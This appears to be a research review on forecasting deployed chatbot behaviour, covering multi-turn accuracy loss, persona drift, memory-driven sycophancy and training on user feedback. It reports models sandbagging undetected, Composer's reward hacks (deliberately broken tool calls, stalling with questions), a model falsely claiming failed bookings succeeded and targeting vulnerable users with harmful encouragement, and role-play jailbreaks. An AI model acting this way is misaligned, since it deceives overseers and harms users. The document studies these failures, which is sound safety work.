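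Developers will find evaluation awareness harder to measure if models reveal less in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that when told to do badly on a test, it could do so without being detected. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

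### When users change what they ask

Forecasts from old conversations also depend on users continuing to ask for similar things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how much users' requests change and whether this affects model performance. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats.

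They divided the English prompts into 12 periods. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of similarity between collections of text, earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54, while random samples averaged 0.96. In the examples they read, later prompts tended to be longer and more specific. One user in the fourth period asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while one in the ninth gave detailed instructions for turning ideas into prompts for an image generator.

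To see whether this mattered, they trained two copies of a model. One learned only from earlier prompts, with answers from OpenAI's models, and the other also learned from prompts from the test period. GPT-4o then compared their answers to new prompts from that period. The copy trained only on earlier prompts lost about 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, with the rest tied. This disadvantage was modest but tended to grow with the time between training and test.

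The results were far more lopsided when the training and test prompts came from different kinds of user or different places. When tested on prompts from one kind of user, a model trained on prompts from another kind lost about 88% of comparisons with a model trained on prompts from the same kind as the test, and won about 2%. The figures for different places were similar. The paper's headline 73% average loss is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over all three kinds of change, not a 73% drop in quality.

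The difference between groups of users may be partly due to the study's design. Prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, by the same measure of similarity, yet the models lost twice as often in the comparisons between groups. In the comparisons over time, both copies of the model had been trained on prompts from the earlier periods, while in the comparisons between groups the copies had no training prompts in common. Heavy users also often sent variations of one template, so the training prompts from this group may have included near-copies of the test questions.

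Seegmiller and Preum studied small models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and measured the quality of answers rather than rates of misbehaviour. Their results matter most to a company that trains a small model on one group of customers and then offers it to another, and are weaker evidence about forecasts for ChatGPT, which has a very large and mixed group of users.

Old conversations are useful for forecasting how a new model will behave in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent models, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that these replays brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in real use, although the conversations took place years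 before that model existed.

The old conversations were much less useful for predicting behaviour in newer uses. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Few WildChat users asked for the sort of work agents do. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

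Public conversations let outsiders compare models from different companies, which no company can do with its private data. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents risky scenarios, the two rankings were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. Ordinary chats may provide some evidence of how models behave in risky situations, but a more cautious explanation is that both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as false statements and poor judgement about when to refuse.

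### Forecasts that would persuade a sceptic

Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". One can accept this and still doubt that the forecasts so far have shown much skill. The original, revised and corrected versions of the registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all not reliably more accurate than using the previous model's rates as the prediction.

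To change the sceptic's mind, a developer would have to publish its forecasts before release and then not change the simulation or the grader until it had published the results. If engineers wanted to improve the simulation in the meantime, they could run the old and new versions side by side. Running both versions would have allowed OpenAI to check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

Forecasting which kinds of misbehaviour will double or halve is the hardest test for a developer, because anyone can predict that a rate will stay roughly the same and usually be right. OpenAI's forecast that lying about tools would triple is the best example so far, but a sceptic would want a series of such successes and a count of the false alarms. Each forecast should also come with a range, and about nine in ten results should fall inside the ranges that the developer describes as 90% likely.

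Outsiders would also need a way to check the count. OpenAI's own models grade the replies, and the company holds the private conversations, so readers currently have to trust both. An independent auditor with access to a random sample of conversations could have people grade some replies by hand, including ones the models had passed. Without this check, a grader that missed the same failures before and after release could make a forecast look accurate when the predicted and measured figures were both too low.

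Rare failures need a different kind of evidence, because a developer may never see enough of them to check a single forecast. The developer could use the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast many uncommon but harmless behaviours, each from a few thousand prompts, and then count them in millions of real conversations. If the forecasts were usually right to within a factor of two or three, a sceptic would have some reason to trust the same method on a dangerous behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Williams and colleagues suggest another approach: replaying more of the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that selection.

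## How a conversation changes a model whose weights are fixed

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its own earlier words affect its later answers, as the user's do. Researchers have measured the effects on the chatbot's accuracy, character and political opinions. When a service stores notes about its users, the effects can also reach later conversations.

### How a reply becomes part of the input

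Call the system prompt s, the user's messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the model's replies r₁, r₂ and so on. The model draws its reply at turn t from

P(rₜ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ)

The user writes only the u terms. Answers are often longer than questions, so much of the context in a long chat may be text the model generated.

The same dependence on context lets a model pick up a task from examples. Suppose a prompt lists "Lovely staff: A", "Cold soup: B" and "Superb wine: A", and ends with "Rude waiter:". A capable model will probably continue with "B", though the prompt contains no explanation that A marks praise and B marks complaints.

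A conversation can also supply examples that nobody intended. If an assistant has flattered the user in four answers, a fifth flattering answer fits the pattern of the text so far. The first may have been flattering only because of random sampling.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft discovered the problem when it gave early users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quotes a conversation in which the chatbot insisted that a user was unhappily married and could not be in love with anyone else. In another, it maintained that the year was still 2022 and that the user's phone was faulty, then added, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot."

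Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February the company limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, most people found their answer within 5 exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60, as Comeau (2023) reports in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

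The limit shortened the context without changing the weights. It was a sensible response if long contexts were the cause, but a few published conversations can't show how much length mattered. The argument about the year shows how a mistake might reinforce itself. Once the chatbot had written that it was 2022, that claim was part of the context for every later reply.

### Instructions that arrive over several messages

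The clearest measurements are of accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with known answers and split the instructions across several messages, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

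In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list, they kept 95% of their original score. So the loss came almost entirely from spreading the information over several messages rather than from rewording it.

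Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The gap was still around 30 points when the temperature was set to zero for both the model and the simulated user. A developer who sees one conversation go well therefore learns little about how the next will go.

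Models seem to go wrong mainly because they answer too soon. Given only the first piece of the snowball problem, a model may guess the missing numbers and offer a full solution, then rely on that solution even after it gets the real numbers. The two reasoning models in the study did no better, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for guesses.

In another experiment, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything as a list in a single message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. But it scored 91% when the same list was sent at the start of a fresh conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchanges must have lowered its score.

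Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss in accuracy was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the test more realistic by having users change their minds. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, switch to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. Each conversation contained six such changes and ended with the same requirements as the original task, so the researchers could use the original answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct results, first with the whole task in one message and then with six changes.

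| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99 → 83 | 99 → 80.5 | 98 → 82 |
| Database queries | 77 → 61 | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 |
| Web research | 53 → 50 | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 |
| Repairing software | 80 → 62 | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 |

GPT-5.5 lost much less than GPT-5.2 on software tasks and database queries, but slightly more on maths problems that were otherwise almost trivial for it. The software test had only 50 tasks, so Gemini's drop there is a single task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* doesn't cover the GPT-6 models. One likely cause of these errors, described in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), is that models treat a withdrawn requirement as still in force because it appears in the conversation.

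Developers may be able to train much of this away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-message behaviour largely closes the gap for instructions that start out incomplete. The study covered five models, at least some of them small. The problem is different when users change their minds, because the model has to discard information as well as wait for it.

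### Testing the effect of a model's own words

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which the user had given the instructions over several messages. They kept every user message, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer.

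With the models' earlier replies removed, 50.9% of the failed conversations on tasks marked right or wrong now succeeded, and 14.7% of the successful ones now failed. Successes had been more than twice as common as failures, so the net gain was modest. Across all tasks and models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Removing the replies helped a great deal when the task was to issue commands to other software but hurt when it was to write code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its earlier replies.

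The replacement also made the context shorter, which might have explained the gain. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a sample of 264 conversations, the short and long replacements raised the score by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068), so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, changing at least one reply improved the result. This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers made about six attempts per conversation and some would have succeeded by chance. When they repeated 60 of the most effective replacements twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation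 to how much it mattered, and no measure of the model's internal activity identified the influential replies across different tasks.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Long conversations can also change the character a model presents. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this persona drift in the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They found a direction in that activity that measures how closely a model resembles its usual assistant character.

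1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded the answers that didn't fit the role.
3. They averaged the model's activity over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for answers given as the ordinary assistant.
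4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the assistant's average. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The method resembles the one used for Anthropic's persona vectors, but it covers the whole range of characters instead of one trait. The researchers also searched for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which end was the assistant, and found nearly the same axis. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to professional ones. Two of the models had versions available from before post-training, and pushing those versions along the axis made them describe themselves more like therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

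Lu and colleagues tested how models move along the axis by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems, and philosophy about AI. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This movement away occurred with each of the three AI models that played the user.

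The difference seems to lie in what the user asks for. A request for a checklist or a technical explanation calls for the kind of answer an assistant gives. A user who demands to know what it feels like to run out of tokens, or who confides a painful experience, invites an answer from someone with feelings and a life. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the one before.

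They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message. This is probably right, but the figures combine all four subjects. A message about grief is also a sign that the conversation is therapy-like, so it may predict the model's position partly because of what was said earlier.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model a role and an innocent question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. Models playing a demon were about as far from the assistant end as models playing an angel, but they complied more often. In one long simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch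 with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Models can also drift back. After being told to play a broker of inside information, Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. A series of ordinary how-to questions then returned it to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

### Holding a model near the assistant

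Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping. If h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, they replace h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the position on the axis. Suppose the minimum is 5. If the position is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

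The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. When they replayed the conversations about delusion and suicide with capping on, Qwen hedged its statements about consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's distress.

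This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it. The 60% reduction is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them successful. None of the three was a leading commercial model, and none reasoned at length before answering.

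Evidence from a working service is more limited. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care, counting replies that strayed from the assistant's function, boundaries or procedure. This definition of drift is broader than movement along an axis. About 10% of replies strayed, and 160 sessions contained at least one such reply. In five of the six kinds of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In memory check-ins, it peaked at 30% of replies about three-quarters of the way through.

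### When stated opinions and actions change

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied whether a model's opinions change as its context grows. They define a belief as the side a model takes when asked, or the side its actions imply, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. They asked each question, gave the model something to do, and asked again in the same context.

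Some models debated moral dilemmas and risky requests with another model that took the opposite side, or faced up to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. Others read up to 80,000 words by political writers, or did their own research on them, and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows how often the models changed sides.

| Model and activity | Stated side changed | Side implied by action changed |
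|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

A developer who only asked Gemini for its opinions would have missed about half of the changes in its actions. Under persuasion, stated opinions changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, points out that an agent can deny that its position has changed and still make different choices. But part of the gap between opinions and actions may be measurement error, because another model judged which side each action implied.

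These percentages count changes in either direction, some of which cancel out. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated answers after reading, but conservative texts produced a net shift of only 7.2 points towards conservative answers. Some of the remaining changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The net shift generally matched the politics of the texts, which chance wouldn't explain.

Geng and colleagues suggest that a text's general outlook affects a model's answers more than what the text says about the topic. In a smaller experiment, they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, up to 200 at a time, and the answers still shifted about as much. However, their measure of closeness could have missed relevant passages.

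In the experiment, Grok 4 only read texts of conservative philosophy, and its weights stayed the same, although the opening of the AIhub summary describes the model as having been "trained" on conservative philosophy.

### When two models talk to each other

If a model's replies influence its later replies, two copies of one model talking to each other should amplify the habits they share. Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more. A tendency that grew by 10% with every reply would be nearly seven times as strong after 20 replies.

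In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) asked whether other models also settle into habits of their own. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. They used a separate program to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result would mostly reflect the model that wrote the reply.

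Conversations between copies of the same model started close together and ended in a different region for each model. Repeated runs with selected models returned to similar regions, and the same pattern appeared when the conversations didn't involve arguing for or against anything. The repeated runs are better evidence of separation than one of the paper's measures, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies and treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation. The squared distance between two sets already includes the spread of both, so the score is always above 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

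When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had talked to a copy of itself. Some models moved further toward their partners than others. On a scale where 0 means staying at its usual endpoint and 1 means reaching the partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation, and its partners began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

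A developer who knows how each model behaves with its own copy can make only a rough guess about a mixed conversation, because final replies also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them. Opinions followed no common pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually drifted towards neutral positions, some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal ended up more in favour of it, and Grok kept its strong support throughout.

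### How memory carries the effects forward

These effects end with the conversation unless the service saves something from it. Many services now have a memory, which *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes as three steps. Software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and formats them for insertion into the new context.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how a user's earlier conversations affect a model's flattery and excessive agreement. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes in which the person asking might be at fault. They gave the models either no context, a student's full conversation history, or a memory profile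 summarising it, and used another model to check whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by that person.

With a short memory profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full history had less effect on these three models. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so developers can apparently build a model that resists the effect. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full history and 15% more agreeable with invented conversations unrelated to the student, so much of its change seems to come from having any earlier conversation in the context.

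A mistaken note can do more lasting damage. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a doubtful claim from a user and write it into a file about that user's preferences. In a later conversation, the model relies on the note without seeing the original exchange, so neither the model nor someone reading that conversation can tell that the claim began as the user's opinion. *PersistBench* (2026) tests a similar failure by asking factual questions when the stored notes contain a user's strong bias or claim to expertise. Models often repeat the user's view even though the question doesn't ask for it.

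### Is it the same function with different input?

One can object that none of this changes the model. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes language models as functions with fixed parameters, which users can't alter by talking to them. On this view, the model only appears to learn because someone, or some software, has added text to the prompt. Its output changes because its input has changed, just as a calculator shows different results for 2 + 2 and 2 + 3.

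The objection is correct about the mechanism, and there is no need to suppose that a model grows tired or becomes attached to a user. Because the context contains everything that has accumulated, engineers can save a conversation that went wrong, edit one reply and run it again, as Li and colleagues did. Users can leave a bad conversation and open a new one. Laban's team recommends first asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting the new conversation from that summary.

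Unlike a calculator, a model writes part of its own input. A developer who knows how a model answers every opening message in a test still doesn't know how it will answer the twentieth message of a conversation, because that depends on 19 earlier replies, each partly random. With only ten kinds of user message and five kinds of reply, a 20-turn conversation could take about 10³⁴ different courses. Many of them probably end in similar ways, as the work on attractors suggests, but developers have to run conversations to find out which ones do.

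This makes it harder to forecast a new model's behavior from old conversations. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model writes only the next reply, and the earlier replies come from the original model. If the new model would have flattered the user from the first message, the simulation starts from a context without that flattery. Letting the new model write every reply would fix this, but the user's recorded messages would then be responding to replies that are no longer in the conversation. Someone would have to simulate the user as well, and the forecast would depend on how well that simulation predicts what people say.

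## How training on users' reactions and on model-written text changes a model

The company that runs a chat service can use users' reactions to train the next version of the model. Its behaviour then depends partly on what pleased users of the previous version. Model-written text can also reach later models through the web pages that developers collect for pretraining.

### From a keypress to new weights

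Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published an account of how it trains a model on users' reactions. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives the company plenty of reactions to train on.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

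0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 when a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, but −0.05 when the chance is 20%, which is worse than showing nothing. A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and Cursor can move that threshold by changing the rewards. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

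Cursor raises the average reward with a method called the policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in this case is the model itself. The formula is

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, and a is the model's action, which may be a particular suggestion or none. The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ means the list of changes, one for each weight, that would increase a quantity fastest, and E means an average over many requests.

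When a programmer accepts a suggestion, the training program calculates how to change each weight to make that suggestion more likely, then multiplies the changes by 0.75. For a rejected suggestion, it multiplies them by −0.25, which reverses their direction and makes them a third as large. This makes rejected suggestions less likely and the alternatives, including showing nothing, more likely. The program averages the changes over a large batch of requests before changing the weights, so a single acceptance or rejection has almost no effect.

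The formula works only with actions that the current model chose. After each update, the recorded reactions are to an older model's actions, so Cursor has to release the new model to get fresh data. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the reactions for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, they would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

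### Two ways to avoid a bad score

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system at Cursor for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result on a set of tests and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

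Cursor compared versions of Composer in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle many times.

Composer also learned two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, which Composer has to make to do things such as read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so a broken call never earned a negative reward. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

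In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the habit from growing. Edits would have become much rarer if staff hadn't noticed the change while monitoring the system and altered the reward.

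Both hacks resemble the behavior Cursor wanted from Tab. If a poor edit loses points and a question doesn't, the model scores better by asking whenever its edit would probably fail. Cursor set up this trade-off deliberately when training Tab but created it by accident when training Composer.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that it is also harder for hacking to go unnoticed. A model that exploits a flaw in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and object when it goes wrong, so each hack serves as a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

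The argument depends on that "if", and Cursor's examples only partly support it. Staff found that Composer was asking too many questions by watching how often it edited code, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any complaints. Cursor has also caught odd habits without real users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, during training in simulated sessions. The developers were monitoring for such behaviour and added rewards to discourage it.

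Programming is nevertheless a favourable case for training on users' reactions, because code that doesn't work causes trouble for the person who accepted it, and Cursor can check later whether an edit is still there. But someone who gets a flattering answer may be pleased with it and never discover what was wrong.

### What people give hearts to

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta unintentionally tested the argument on a chatbot. They trained a model on the heart emojis that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the probability of a heart and used its predictions as a reward. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weights for the heart reward. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

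| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and more likely to end the conversation. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", especially when the user's message was unclear.

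The version with the most obvious reward hacking got the most hearts, so users' reactions didn't expose the problem. The researchers found it by reading the model's replies. The paper's introduction says that training raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% rise lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and safety scores fell too. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

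Han and colleagues could predict very well how often users would react with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the model not trained to win hearts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. A company can use such a forecast to estimate how much users will like a new version, but not to learn which behaviors will make them like it.

Meta was more cautious with its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta based the main reward on trained annotators' judgements because users' reactions were too noisy. It also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to help select training examples.

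Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but with version 12, the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The automatic scorer had preferred version 12's replies 70.7% of the time in tests based on user conversations, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time in tests based on internal conversations. The team concluded that training had led the model to write replies that the scorer could not judge reliably, and it now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

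Scoring models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on judgements up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators about 56% to 58% of the time on three later batches of recorded conversations. On live chats it agreed 50% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Retraining the scorer on each new batch restored most of its accuracy, so the standard used to train the chat model changed as that model changed.

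### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a released product. The company usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones in a single model. For this version, the candidates included ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

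One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus w times the approval score. If one change sets w to 0.15, the candid answer still has the higher total, 0.875 to 0.835. A second change of the same size would look equally safe when tested without the first. With both changes, w is 0.3, and the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.97 to 0.95.

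The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but flattery wasn't on their list of things to check. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' concerns, and it released the model.

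The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new reward. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will also raise its score on a test that measures approval. The testers were the only independent check, and Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the figures over them.

After the release was complete, OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and reading feedback. It then made the emergency edit to the system prompt and restored the previous weights. The company later said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to block launches over problems of personality, reliability or deception even when the metrics look good, to add tests for flattery, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one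 because it expected users to notice little difference.

It is still unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without it, and other changes in the same update may have contributed.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In a laboratory study from the year before, training on approval had much worse effects than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. The researchers trained the model after each round of conversations, then began another round.

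In one setting, simulated users asked for help booking a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a setting modelled on therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. These habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

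The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their background details and gave them harmful answers, while behaving properly with the rest. Giving everyone harmful answers would have lost far more approval than it gained. In the main experiment, the background details implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target these users when the details implied neither.

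Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of travelling, which was harder to spot. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

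Published tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the manipulative models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples improved the test scores without removing the harm, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

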